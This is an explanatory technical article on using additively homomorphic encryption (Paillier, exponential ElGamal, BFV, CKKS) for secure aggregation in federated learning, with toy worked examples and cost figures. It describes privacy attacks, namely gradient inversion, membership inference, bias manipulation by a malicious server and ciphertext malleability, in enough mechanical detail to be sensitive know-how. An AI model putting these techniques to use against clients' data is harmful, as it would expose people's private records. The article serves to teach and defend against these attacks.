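# Additively homomorphic encryption in federated learning: secure aggregation and its limits for robust aggregation

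## Federated learning and the two threats to it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many owners hold, without any of them handing the data over. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into an updated model and sends that out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that people would rather not upload.

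Additively homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers without decrypting them, so it can combine everyone's contributions without reading any. This works very well for ordinary federated learning, where the server needs little more than a sum, but poorly for defences against harmful contributions, which need to compare contributions with one another.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, training goes in rounds. The server picks some of the participants, the clients, and sends each of them the current weights *w*ₜ. Client *k* has *n*ₖ training examples. It works through them in small batches, once or several times over, and after each batch it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the model's error. It finds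 that direction from the gradient, which holds one number per weight and measures how the error responds to it. The client ends up with weights *w*ₖ of its own and returns them, and the server takes a weighted average:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) · *w*ₖ

Here *n* is the total number of examples across the participating clients, so a client with more data has more influence on the average. Because all the clients start from the same *w*ₜ, they can equivalently send only their changes, Δₖ = *w*ₖ − *w*ₜ, and the server adds the weighted average of the changes to *w*ₜ. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client takes a single step per round and sends the gradient itself. Either way, the vector a client sends is called its update.

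The extra local work in FedAvg reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, which would limit training far more than computation on the phone. In their experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one-step training.

Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 scans train a model together, and take a single weight that currently stands at 0.50.

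| Client | Examples | Share of data | Change to the weight | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The last column adds up to +0.02, so the new weight is 0.52. An unweighted average would have moved it by 0.05, mostly because of A's update, which is based on only 100 scans. Each hospital can also multiply its update by its number of scans before sending it. A then sends 100 × 0.20 = 20, B sends −30 and C sends 30; the server adds these to get 20 and divides by 1,000. The server needs only the sum, but in plain federated learning it receives each hospital's number separately, for every weight in the model.

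### What a single update gives away

McMahan and colleagues argued, correctly, that an update never contains more information than the raw data and generally contains much less. But an update can still reveal a lot, as their own example shows. If a model's input is a list of the words in a text, only the weights attached to those words get a non-zero gradient, so anyone who reads the gradient knows which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues expected it to be harder to extract information from the summed gradients of an image model.

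Reconstructing training data from an update is called gradient inversion. In one approach, the attacker starts with a random image, computes the gradient the model would produce on it, and repeatedly adjusts the image until that gradient matches the client's. Another approach solves for the image directly. Suppose each neuron in the model's first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs zero unless the total is positive. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is *c* · *x*, where *x* is the image and *c* is a single number, and the gradient for its bias is *c*. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the image exactly. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the server receives 0.1 and 0.2, and their ratio is 0.5.

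When several images activate the same neuron, the ratio gives a useless blend of them, which long limited this kind of attack to small batches or to a fraction of the images in large ones. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got around this by subtracting each image's contribution once the image is recovered. The server can compute that contribution to every neuron's gradient because it has the model. After the subtraction, some neurons have only one image left, which the server recovers in turn. A wrongly recovered image would corrupt later recoveries, so before each subtraction the attack runs the candidate image through the model and checks that one of the possible labels reproduces the bias gradient the client sent.

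The attack, in which the server only reads one gradient, recovered on average 99.7% of the ImageNet photographs in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128, and 17.5% in batches of 256. These results are for a single gradient step on a model with random initial weights and a first layer of the kind just described, with 1,000 neurons. Recovery also depended on the data. The same attack recovered just under half of a batch of 64 handwritten digits from MNIST. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi left FedAvg, which uses many local steps, to future work.

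Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to working systems. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with experiments, found that inversion gets much harder as clients take more local steps, that it works only early in training, and that clients can weaken it by simple means such as rounding their gradients. It also claimed that a server which only observes could recover at most one image by solving equations, but that claim no longer holds. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics some support. In a system where four medical centres learn to turn MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, inversion produced only coarse anatomy, even with one image per batch. The study used an older trial-and-error attack, though, so a stronger one might do better. For text, many local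 steps may offer little protection. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) rebuilt sentences from the gradients of language models, and on GPT-2 the reconstructions still scored about 95 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap after ten local passes over the data. The leak seems to depend heavily on the architecture and the training set-up, and a hospital would not want to rely on these to protect patient records.

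Membership inference is a less ambitious attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a client trained on it. If a clinic trains a model on patients with one disease, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that they have the disease. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on the fact that the gradient of a simple layer is a mixture of the layer's inputs. The model's internal representation of a text in the batch can therefore be built by combining pieces of the gradient, while the representation of any other text almost certainly cannot. The server tests a text by measuring the mismatch between its representation and the closest one that can be built this way.

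The usual score for such attacks is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. From one round's gradient, with batches of 16 texts, Deng and colleagues reached 1.0 on two sets of short sentences and between 0.73 and 0.94 on sets of longer or more uneven reviews. Raggio and colleagues, using a different method, got 0.92 to 0.99 against their medical centres. They assumed the attacker already has the patient's original scans, so these figures are an upper bound. When they let the server see only the sum of the updates, the AUC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. They read this as close to chance, but 0.23 is well below 0.5, and an attacker who reversed that ranking would score 0.77.

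In all of these attacks, the server works from an individual client's update, so the natural remedy is to hide individual updates and give the server only their sum.

### A client that sends a harmful update

Federated averaging does not ensure that a client sends the update honest training would produce. A faulty scanner can corrupt the client's data, or an attacker can take over the client and choose the update directly. A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, whether through fault or malice.

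Raggio and colleagues also replaced one centre's training images with pure noise. This alone made the averaged model useless for everyone, because each update shifts the mean. Other attacks are harder to notice. In earlier work that they review, a single compromised client needed only one round to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen.

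A server that can read the updates has some defence against tampering. It can compare them and discard any that differ sharply from the rest, or replace the mean with a robust rule, which gives extreme values less influence. When Raggio and colleagues added only a little noise, however, a robust rule helped less consistently. They suspect that mild tampering looks much like the ordinary differences between hospitals.

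A server that sees only the sum cannot tell whether an unusual total is honest. In the example of the three hospitals, the honest total was 20. If the server gets 520 instead, all three hospitals may have had good reason for a large change, or C may have sent 530 instead of 30. Looking at the encrypted contributions one by one does not help, because an encrypted 530 looks no different from an encrypted 30. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict as fundamental, because robust rules have to inspect and compare the individual contributions that privacy mechanisms are designed to hide.

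### Keys, and what the parties might do

Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may have, to turn a message *m* into a ciphertext, Enc(*m*), that only the matching secret key can turn back into *m*. With an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone can combine Enc(*m*₁) and Enc(*m*₂) into Enc(*m*₁ + *m*₂) without learning either number. Addition is the only operation that averaging needs on the encrypted updates, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call schemes limited to one operation the natural choice for it. Privacy then depends on who has the secret key, since a server that had it could decrypt each update as easily as the sum.

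Whether such a system is private also depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest party (many papers write "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages, departing from the protocol or posing as someone else. A proof of privacy against semi-honest servers does not cover malicious ones. The server in the ImageNet experiments was semi-honest. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tried a malicious server, which alters the biases of the first layer before it sends the model out, so that fewer images share a neuron. At a batch size of 300, the malicious server recovered 98% of the photographs, while the semi-honest server recovered 12%.

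Parties may also collude by pooling their keys and messages against the rest. No encryption can prevent some of the leaks that result. If hospitals A and B tell the server that they sent 20 and −30, the server can subtract both from the total of 20 to get C's 30. The standard definition of privacy, aggregator obliviousness, allows for this. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of cryptographic aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, defines it to mean that a semi-honest server colluding with some of the clients learns nothing about the others beyond the sum of their inputs. If only one honest client remains, that sum is its update, so the guarantee does not protect that client.

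### Institutions and devices

The hospitals in the example are in the cross-silo setting, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it. This setting typically has 2 to 100 organisations, which are nearly always online. The server knows each one by name, and they can keep information from one round to the next. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or sensors, up to ten billion of them. Each will probably take part only once in a given task, and 5% or more of the participants in any round drop out because a battery runs low or a connection fails.

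*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who build cross-silo systems, reports that the most prominent systems in production are cross-device. Designers of encrypted systems have mostly chosen the cross-silo setting instead, because clients have to agree on keys before training starts and, in some designs, return at the end of a round to help decrypt the result. Ten hospitals can manage this, but a phone may drop out halfway through the round. Encryption also makes every message larger, and phones have the slowest connections.

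### The task

Mansouri and colleagues define secure aggregation as computing the sum of the clients' inputs without disclosing any single input. This meets the demand for privacy but not another demand in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), that a group of malicious clients cannot compromise the result as long as enough honest clients take part. The same paper acknowledges that one Byzantine client can manipulate a linear aggregate and keep the model from converging.

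The task must therefore allow functions other than the sum. Each of *K* clients has a private update, *u*₁ to *u*_K. The clients and the server must jointly compute a publicly known function *f*(*u*₁, …, *u*_K) without any party learning more about another party's update than the result reveals.

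## How encrypted numbers are added

The simplest function the server might have to compute on private updates is their sum. Several encryption schemes let it add encrypted numbers, but they use quite different mathematics, which affects how large a sum they can handle, whether the result is exact, and how likely someone is to break them.

### The Paillier scheme

*Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999) described the best-known additively homomorphic scheme. The scheme uses modular arithmetic, in which the result of each operation is divided by a fixed number, the modulus, and only the remainder is kept. For example, 20 + 20 is 5 modulo 35.

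To generate keys, the key holder picks two large secret primes of the same length, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* as the public key. (This *n* is unrelated to the number of training examples.) The private key consists of two numbers, λ and μ, that are easy to compute from the primes. λ is the least common multiple of *p* − 1 and *q* − 1. μ is the inverse of λ modulo *n*, so λ · μ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. In practice, the primes have more than a thousand bits each, but *p* = 5 and *q* = 7 are enough to follow every step. Then *n* = 35 and *n*² = 1225. The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12, so λ = 12, and μ = 3 because 12 × 3 = 36 = 35 + 1.

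A message *m* is a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. To encrypt it, a client picks a random number *r* below *n* that shares no factor with *n*, and computes

Enc(*m*) = (1 + *n*)ᵐ · *r*ⁿ mod *n*²

The factor (1 + *n*)ᵐ carries the message. It expands to 1 + *mn* plus terms divisible by *n*², which vanish modulo *n*², leaving 1 + *mn*. The factor *r*ⁿ masks this number. For the message 4, the first factor is 1 + 4 × 35 = 141. With *r* = 2, the mask is 2³⁵, which is 18 modulo 1225. The client multiplies the two factors to get 141 × 18 = 2538 and sends the remainder modulo 1225, which is 88.

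To decrypt, the key holder raises the ciphertext to the power λ, which removes the mask. By a theorem of Carmichael, any permitted *r* raised to the power *n*λ gives 1 modulo *n*², so only 1 + λ*mn* remains. The key holder then subtracts 1, divides by *n* to get λ*m*, and multiplies by μ to get *m*. For the ciphertext 88, the calculation is 88¹² = 456 modulo 1225, then 455 / 35 = 13, then 13 × 3 = 39, which is 4 modulo 35.

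Now suppose that the server multiplies two ciphertexts:

Enc(*m*₁) · Enc(*m*₂) = (1 + *n*)^(*m*₁ + *m*₂) · (*r*₁*r*₂)ⁿ mod *n*²

The exponents add, and the two masks combine into one. The result has the form of an encryption of *m*₁ + *m*₂ with the random number *r*₁*r*₂, although the server knows neither the messages nor the random numbers.

| | Message | *r* | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 4 | 2 | 88 |
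| Another client | 9 | 3 | 712 |
| Product of the ciphertexts, modulo 1225 | 13 | 6 | 181 |

To decrypt 181, the key holder computes 181¹² modulo 1225, which is 561. They then subtract 1 and divide by 35 to get 16, and multiply by 3 to get 48, which is 13 modulo 35.

Raising a ciphertext of *m* to a known power *k* gives an encryption of *k* · *m*. For example, 88 encrypts 4, and its cube modulo 1225 is 372, which decrypts to 12. The server can use this to weight clients differently, for instance by how many examples they have. It can also add a known constant *k* by multiplying a ciphertext by (1 + *n*)ᵏ. Together, these operations let it compute any linear function of the updates, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights that do not depend on the encrypted values. There is no known way to turn encryptions of *m*₁ and *m*₂ into an encryption of *m*₁ · *m*₂ without the private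 key.

The sum has to stay below *n*, or it wraps around as 20 + 20 did. A real *n* of 3,072 bits is about 925 digits long, so a sum of single weights never gets near it. But encrypting one weight at a time wastes most of the space, because a ciphertext is a number modulo *n*² and takes up 6,144 bits even if the weight inside it has only 32. The Damgård–Jurik scheme from 2001 generalises Paillier's, which is the case *s* = 1, by taking messages modulo *n*ˢ and producing ciphertexts modulo *n*ˢ⁺¹ for any positive whole number *s*. A larger *s* means less overhead for a full message. With *s* = 4, a ciphertext is only a quarter longer than the largest message it can hold, but this helps only if clients pack many weights into each message.

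### Why every encryption needs fresh randomness

Without the mask, the encryption of 4 would be 141, and anyone could subtract 1 and divide by 35 to recover the 4. Using the same mask twice is also unsafe. If a client encrypts 4 in one round and 9 in the next, both times with *r* = 2, the ciphertexts are 88 and 788. Dividing 788 by 88 modulo 1225 cancels the mask and leaves 176, or 1 + 5 × 35, so the server learns that the value rose by 5.

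Encryption needs randomness, whatever formula hides the message. If each number had only one ciphertext, anyone could encrypt guesses with the public key and look for a match. Many entries in a model update are zero, so they are easy to guess. With one fixed ciphertext for zero, the server could see which entries were not zero, and in the text example from McMahan and colleagues, that would reveal the words a user typed. Paillier's scheme avoids this by giving every message many ciphertexts. In the toy version, 4 has 24 ciphertexts, one for each permitted *r*, and *r* = 3 gives 1062.

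The formal goal is semantic security, which is defined by a test. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which one was encrypted. The scheme is semantically secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. A server that sees only ciphertexts and the public key then learns nothing about an update except its length, as *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* puts it. The guarantee does not cover what the decrypted total reveals, and it does not protect updates from whoever holds the secret key.

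Paillier proved that the scheme is semantically secure if and only if masks are hard to recognise. Suppose an attacker knows that a ciphertext contains either *m*₀ or *m*₁. Dividing it by (1 + *n*) to the power *m*₀ leaves only the mask if the message was *m*₀, and a number that isn't a mask if it was *m*₁. So anyone who can distinguish masks from other possible ciphertexts can tell the messages apart, and the reverse is also true. In the toy scheme, 24 of the 840 possible ciphertexts are masks. The decisional composite residuosity assumption is that no efficient method can distinguish masks from other possible ciphertexts when *n* is large.

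Anyone who can factor *n* can compute the private key and break the scheme. It is not known whether breaking the scheme requires factoring, and Paillier seriously doubted that the two problems are equally hard. Someone might therefore find a way to recognise masks even if factoring remained hard and RSA, a much more common encryption scheme, remained secure.

### ElGamal with the message in the exponent

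In ElGamal encryption, from 1985, combining two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product of their messages. In a variant called exponential ElGamal, the client encrypts *g*ᵐ instead of *m*, where *g* is a fixed public number. Combining two ciphertexts then gives an encryption of *g* to the power *m*₁ + *m*₂, because multiplying powers of *g* adds their exponents.

The private key is a random number *x*, and the public key is *h* = *g*ˣ. To encrypt *m*, the client picks a fresh random *y* and sends the pair (*g*ʸ, *g*ᵐ · *h*ʸ). The server adds two messages by multiplying their pairs part by part. To decrypt a pair, the key holder raises the first part to the power *x*, which gives *h*ʸ, and divides the second part by it to get *g*ᵐ.

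With *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, working modulo 23, *h* is 8. Encrypting 2 with *y* = 4 gives (16, 8), and encrypting 3 with *y* = 5 gives (9, 13). Multiplying the matching entries gives (6, 12). The key holder cubes 6 to get 9, then divides 12 by 9 modulo 23, which also gives 9. The first five powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 9, so the sum is 5.

The key holder had to find that 5 by search. Recovering an exponent from *g*ᵐ is the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme is secure only if this problem is hard, since anyone who could solve it in general could compute *x* from *h*. Decryption therefore works only if the sum is small. Suppose 100 clients each send a 16-bit number. Their sum is at most about 6.6 million, and a standard shortcut that stores a table of powers reduces the search to roughly the square root of that, about 2,600 steps. This is quick for one number, but the key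 holder has to repeat it for every weight in the model. A Byzantine client can also easily sabotage a round by encrypting a number so large that the total falls outside the searchable range and nobody can read the result.

In return, ciphertexts are short, because designers in practice replace numbers modulo a prime with points on an elliptic curve, where discrete logarithms are harder to find for a given size. On a 256-bit curve, a ciphertext takes about 64 bytes, compared with 768 bytes for Paillier with a 3,072-bit *n*.

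### Adding with noise: BFV and CKKS

Newer systems mostly use lattice-based encryption, which uses small random errors to hide messages. Two such schemes, BFV and CKKS, can also multiply ciphertexts, but they work well when used only for addition.

A toy version with single numbers shows the principle. Work modulo 1000, with the secret key *s* = 7 and messages from 0 to 19. To encrypt *m*, the client picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and sends *a* together with

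*b* = 50*m* + *e* − 7*a* mod 1000

The scale factor of 50 leaves a gap between neighbouring messages, so a small error cannot turn one message into another. The server adds messages by adding their ciphertexts.

| | Message | *a* | Error | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 4 | 321 | +3 | 956 |
| Another client | 9 | 118 | −2 | 622 |
| Sum, modulo 1000 | 13 | 439 | +1 | 578 |

The key holder computes *b* + 7*a* = 578 + 3073 = 3651, which is 651 modulo 1000. Dividing by 50 gives 13.02. BFV rounds this to the nearest whole number and returns 13 as the exact answer, while CKKS keeps 13.02 as an approximate answer.

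Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the messages could find the secret key by ordinary algebra. The errors turn this task into a problem called learning with errors, which researchers believe is very hard once the secret is long. (In the toy version, an attacker could try all 1,000 keys.) BFV and CKKS replace the single numbers with polynomials of *N* coefficients, where *N* is a power of two, and reduce every product modulo *x*ᴺ + 1. The corresponding problem is called ring learning with errors. One ciphertext then holds *N* numbers, and a single addition acts on all of them.

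The toy version also requires the client to know the secret key. In the real schemes, the public key is a pair of polynomials: a random *p*₁, and *p*₀ = −*s* · *p*₁ + *e*, which looks random because of the error *e*. The client picks a random polynomial *u* with small coefficients and two more errors, and sends

*c*₀ = Δ*m* + *u* · *p*₀ + *e*₀ and *c*₁ = *u* · *p*₁ + *e*₁

where Δ is the scale factor. The key holder computes *c*₀ + *c*₁ · *s*. The large random parts cancel and leave Δ*m* + (*u* · *e* + *e*₀ + *e*₁ · *s*). Everything in the brackets is noise, and it is small because every factor in it is small. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* sets the two schemes side by side for this use. Key generation, encryption and addition are the same in both, and apart from the choice of parameters they differ only in the last step of decryption.

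Adding ciphertexts also adds their noise. If the noise in each fresh ciphertext is at most *B*, the noise in a sum of *K* ciphertexts is at most *K* · *B*, and usually nearer √*K* · *B* because positive and negative errors partly cancel. BFV decrypts the sum correctly as long as the total noise stays below half the scale factor. In the toy version that limit is 25, so with errors of at most 3 the server can safely add eight ciphertexts. Real schemes use a much larger modulus, and allowing for a thousand clients adds only about ten bits to it. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known weight multiplies its noise by the same weight, so the hospital with 600 scans would do better to scale its update before encrypting it than to have the server scale the ciphertext.

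CKKS has no such threshold, and its results become less precise as the noise grows. This is usually acceptable for averaging, since the updates are rough estimates from random batches. But the noise left in a CKKS result depends on the secret key, and someone who sees enough of it may be able to recover the key.

### How safe the schemes are at the end of 2026

| Scheme | How the server adds | What the key holder gets | What would break it |
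|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier | Multiplies ciphertexts | Exact sum, if below *n* | Factoring, or recognising masks |
| Exponential ElGamal | Multiplies both parts | Exact sum, if small enough to search for | Finding discrete logarithms |
| BFV | Adds both parts | Exact sum, if the noise is small | Solving ring learning with errors |
| CKKS | Adds both parts | Sum with a small error | Solving ring learning with errors |

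By the usual estimates, Paillier with a 3,072-bit *n* and ElGamal on a 256-bit curve both offer 128-bit security, meaning the best attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A large quantum computer would break both, because Shor's algorithm factors numbers and finds discrete logarithms efficiently.

The size of the quantum computer needed is uncertain. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Londe (2026) estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit *n* would take 3.14 days on about 23,000 cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits that strongly suppress bit-flip errors. Computing a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve would take one hour on at most 30,000 cat qubits. These figures assume no bit flips. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, factoring would need about 45,000 qubits. An earlier estimate by Craig Gidney, using more conventional qubits, was about a million. Ivezic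 (2026) pointed out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes none of the qubits is defective. A 3,072-bit *n* would require more qubits in either design.

Ordinary computers are much further from breaking Paillier by factoring. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher had factored an 896-bit number using the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors. Ivezic judged 2,048-bit numbers to be still out of reach.

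The security of elliptic curves is harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes and said there was no immediate threat. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might do as a stopgap. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) took the agency's continued acceptance of RSA with at least 3,072 bits as a sign that AI systems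 have made no progress on factoring.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified a 384-bit curve and 3,072-bit RSA, so the new advisory would make the same choices with or without an attack. This objection weakens the evidence that RSA is safe as much as the evidence that small curves are unsafe. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been told about the findings, said people should assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The public evidence does not settle the matter, but it would be hard to justify building a new ElGamal system on a 256-bit curve now. Paillier might still be insecure even if factoring is hard, because its security rests on the stronger assumption about masks.

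Lattice schemes are the usual choice for resisting attacks by quantum computers, and most of the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST rely on them. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of the underlying problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers some of whom Anthropic had briefed, found the attack far from practical. Against the smallest versions of two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough, and older attacks need less computation. The result matters because, for certain rings, the computation needed grows much more slowly with the degree *N* than researchers had expected.

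These are the rings of polynomials modulo *x*ᴺ + 1, with *N* a power of two, that BFV and CKKS use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, noted that the standardised schemes have degrees of only 256 to 1,024, while the attack gives an advantage only at extremely large degrees. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and gain strength by using more polynomials, and the computation the attack needs rises steeply with that number. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this scaling. BFV and CKKS are closer to the case that favours the attack, because their secret is a single polynomial and they gain strength from a higher degree, usually in the thousands or tens of thousands. CIRG does not estimate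 how much computation the attack would need for such parameters, so its reassurance about the NIST standards does not automatically extend to homomorphic encryption.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Neither development has broken a lattice scheme in use. Breaking Paillier or ElGamal with a quantum computer would take far fewer resources than the new lattice attack, and an eavesdropper can store encrypted updates today and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. Lattice schemes still look like the safer choice for hospitals, whose records stay sensitive for decades.

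### Changing a ciphertext without reading it

The operations that let the server add also let anyone else with the public key tamper with a ciphertext, a property called malleability. In the toy Paillier scheme, multiplying 88 by 36 gives 718, which decrypts to 5 instead of 4. The attacker does not need to know that the message was 4. Multiplying the second part of an ElGamal ciphertext by *g* has the same effect, as does adding 50 to *b* in the toy lattice scheme.

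Suppose an attacker on the network, without learning any hospital's update, replaces hospital A's Paillier ciphertext with its inverse modulo *n*². That turns A's 20 into −20, so the total drops from 20 to −20, and the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48 instead of rising to 0.52.

Semantic security does not rule out changes to a ciphertext, because it concerns only what an attacker can learn. Security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks is a stronger standard that does forbid such changes, so no additively homomorphic scheme can meet it. Clients can sign their ciphertexts to stop outsiders from altering them on the way to the server. But signatures do not constrain the server in the same way, because it must produce a new ciphertext that no client has signed.

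A malicious server can exploit this. Multiplying 88 by 607, the mask for *r* = 3, gives 741, which is another encryption of 4. Nobody can link 741 to 88 without the private key, so the server could disguise one client's ciphertext this way and send it to the key holder as the total. If the key holder decrypted it and returned the result, the server would learn that client's update.

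## From model updates to ciphertexts: encoding, packing and cost

Paillier and BFV add whole numbers, but a model update consists of small positive and negative fractions, often millions of them. Before encrypting, each client must convert these fractions to whole numbers that still give the right answer when the server adds them. How clients do this largely determines the overhead of encrypted averaging. If they encrypt each number separately, an update can grow more than a hundredfold. Packing many numbers into one ciphertext avoids most of that growth.

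### Turning fractions into whole numbers

The client first clips the update. It picks a limit α, replaces every value above α with α, and replaces every value below −α with −α. It then divides the range from −α to α into equal steps and rounds each value to a step, which is known as quantization. With *r* bits per value, the code for a value *g* is

code(*g*) = round((2ʳ − 1) · (*g* + α) / 2α)

Adding α makes every code non-negative, so −α becomes 0 and α becomes 2ʳ − 1. If *K* clients contribute and their codes add up to *S*, then the sum of their values is approximately

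2α · *S* / (2ʳ − 1) − *K*α

In the three-hospital example, the changes are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. With α = 1 and 8 bits, their codes are 153, 115 and 134. The total of 402 decodes to 0.153, while the true sum is 0.15. With 16 bits, the result is 0.15001.

The term *K*α removes the α that each client added, so whoever decodes the sum must know how many clients contributed. If hospital B drops out and nobody notices, the sum decodes to −0.75 instead of +0.25. Paillier can also handle negative numbers by writing −5 as *n* − 5. Adding 8 then gives *n* + 3, which is 3 modulo *n*, and the decoder treats results in the upper half of the range as negative. CKKS accepts fractions directly, but it also multiplies them by a scale factor and rounds. In tests reported in *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a 14-bit scale factor lowered accuracy by up to 1.85 percentage points, while factors of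 33 bits or more did not lower it.

A high limit α makes the steps coarse, while a low one cuts off large changes. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the gradients in each layer follow a bell curve and calculates the α that minimises the combined error from clipping and rounding. To estimate the width of the curve, the server needs the range of each client's values in every layer, which is private information. *FLASHE* (Jiang, Wang and Liu, 2021) avoids this by estimating the width from earlier global updates.

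Zhang and colleagues also round at random, so that 2.3 becomes 3 with 30% probability and 2 otherwise. This preserves very small values on average instead of always turning them into zero. Their image classifier reached 74.0% accuracy with 16-bit codes, the same as without quantization, but only 71.5% with 8-bit codes.

### Weighting clients by their data

Each client can weight its update as the three hospitals did, by multiplying it by its number of examples before encoding. The division by the total number of examples has to come after decryption, because additive schemes cannot perform ordinary division. The server could multiply an encrypted 20 by the inverse of 1,000 modulo *n*, but the result would decrypt to an enormous whole number, not 0.02. Clients that want to keep their numbers of examples secret can encrypt those too and reveal only the total, as Jiang and colleagues suggest.

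Weighted values need more space. An unweighted sum of three 16-bit codes fits in 18 bits, but if the hospitals multiply their codes by 100, 300 and 600, the sum needs 26. They can avoid this by multiplying their updates by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 before encoding, but then each has to know the total number of scans in advance.

Alternatively, the server can apply the weights to the ciphertexts. Jin and colleagues do this, although they found that NVIDIA's toolkit, FLARE, saves time by having clients scale their own updates. They prefer the slower method when the server's weights are meant to stay secret from the clients.

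### A million parameters under Paillier

With a 2,048-bit *n*, each Paillier ciphertext is 512 bytes, so a million parameters encrypted one by one take up 512 MB, compared with 4 MB as unencrypted 32-bit numbers.

Packing uses the empty space by writing several numbers side by side. In decimal notation, a client could pack 12 and 7 as 012007, and another could pack 5 and 9 as 005009. Adding these gives 017016, which contains both sums, 17 and 16. This works as long as each sum fits in its three digits.

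In binary, each number gets a lane with a fixed number of bits. Suppose ten clients use 16-bit codes. The largest possible sum is 10 × 65,535 = 655,350, which fits in 20 bits, so each lane needs four spare bits. A 2,048-bit message holds 102 of these lanes.

| | One value per ciphertext | 102 values per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertexts | 1,000,000 | 9,804 |
| Size | 512 MB | 5.0 MB |
| Encryption time | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |

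The times are calculated from a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who encrypted 900,000 numbers in 1,153 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. A 3,072-bit *n*, which gives the usual 128-bit security, hardly changes the size of the packed update, because the longer ciphertexts also hold more lanes. But encryption would take about 23 seconds.

Packing does not combine well with sparsification, which saves bandwidth by having each client send only its largest changes, for instance the top 10%. Different clients choose different positions, so the server has to line up their values before adding them. It can do this when each value is encrypted separately, but it cannot rearrange the lanes inside a ciphertext. Jiang and colleagues calculated that sending the top 10% as separate Paillier ciphertexts still takes 20 times as much traffic as sending the whole update unencrypted.

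### BatchCrypt and FLASHE

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead of unpacked Paillier encryption in FATE, an open-source toolkit from the Chinese bank WeBank. Nine clients in data centres on three continents spent about 80% of each training step encrypting and decrypting, and less than 0.5% computing gradients. The researchers' contacts at WeBank said that most of the bank's federated applications ran without encryption because the overhead was too high.

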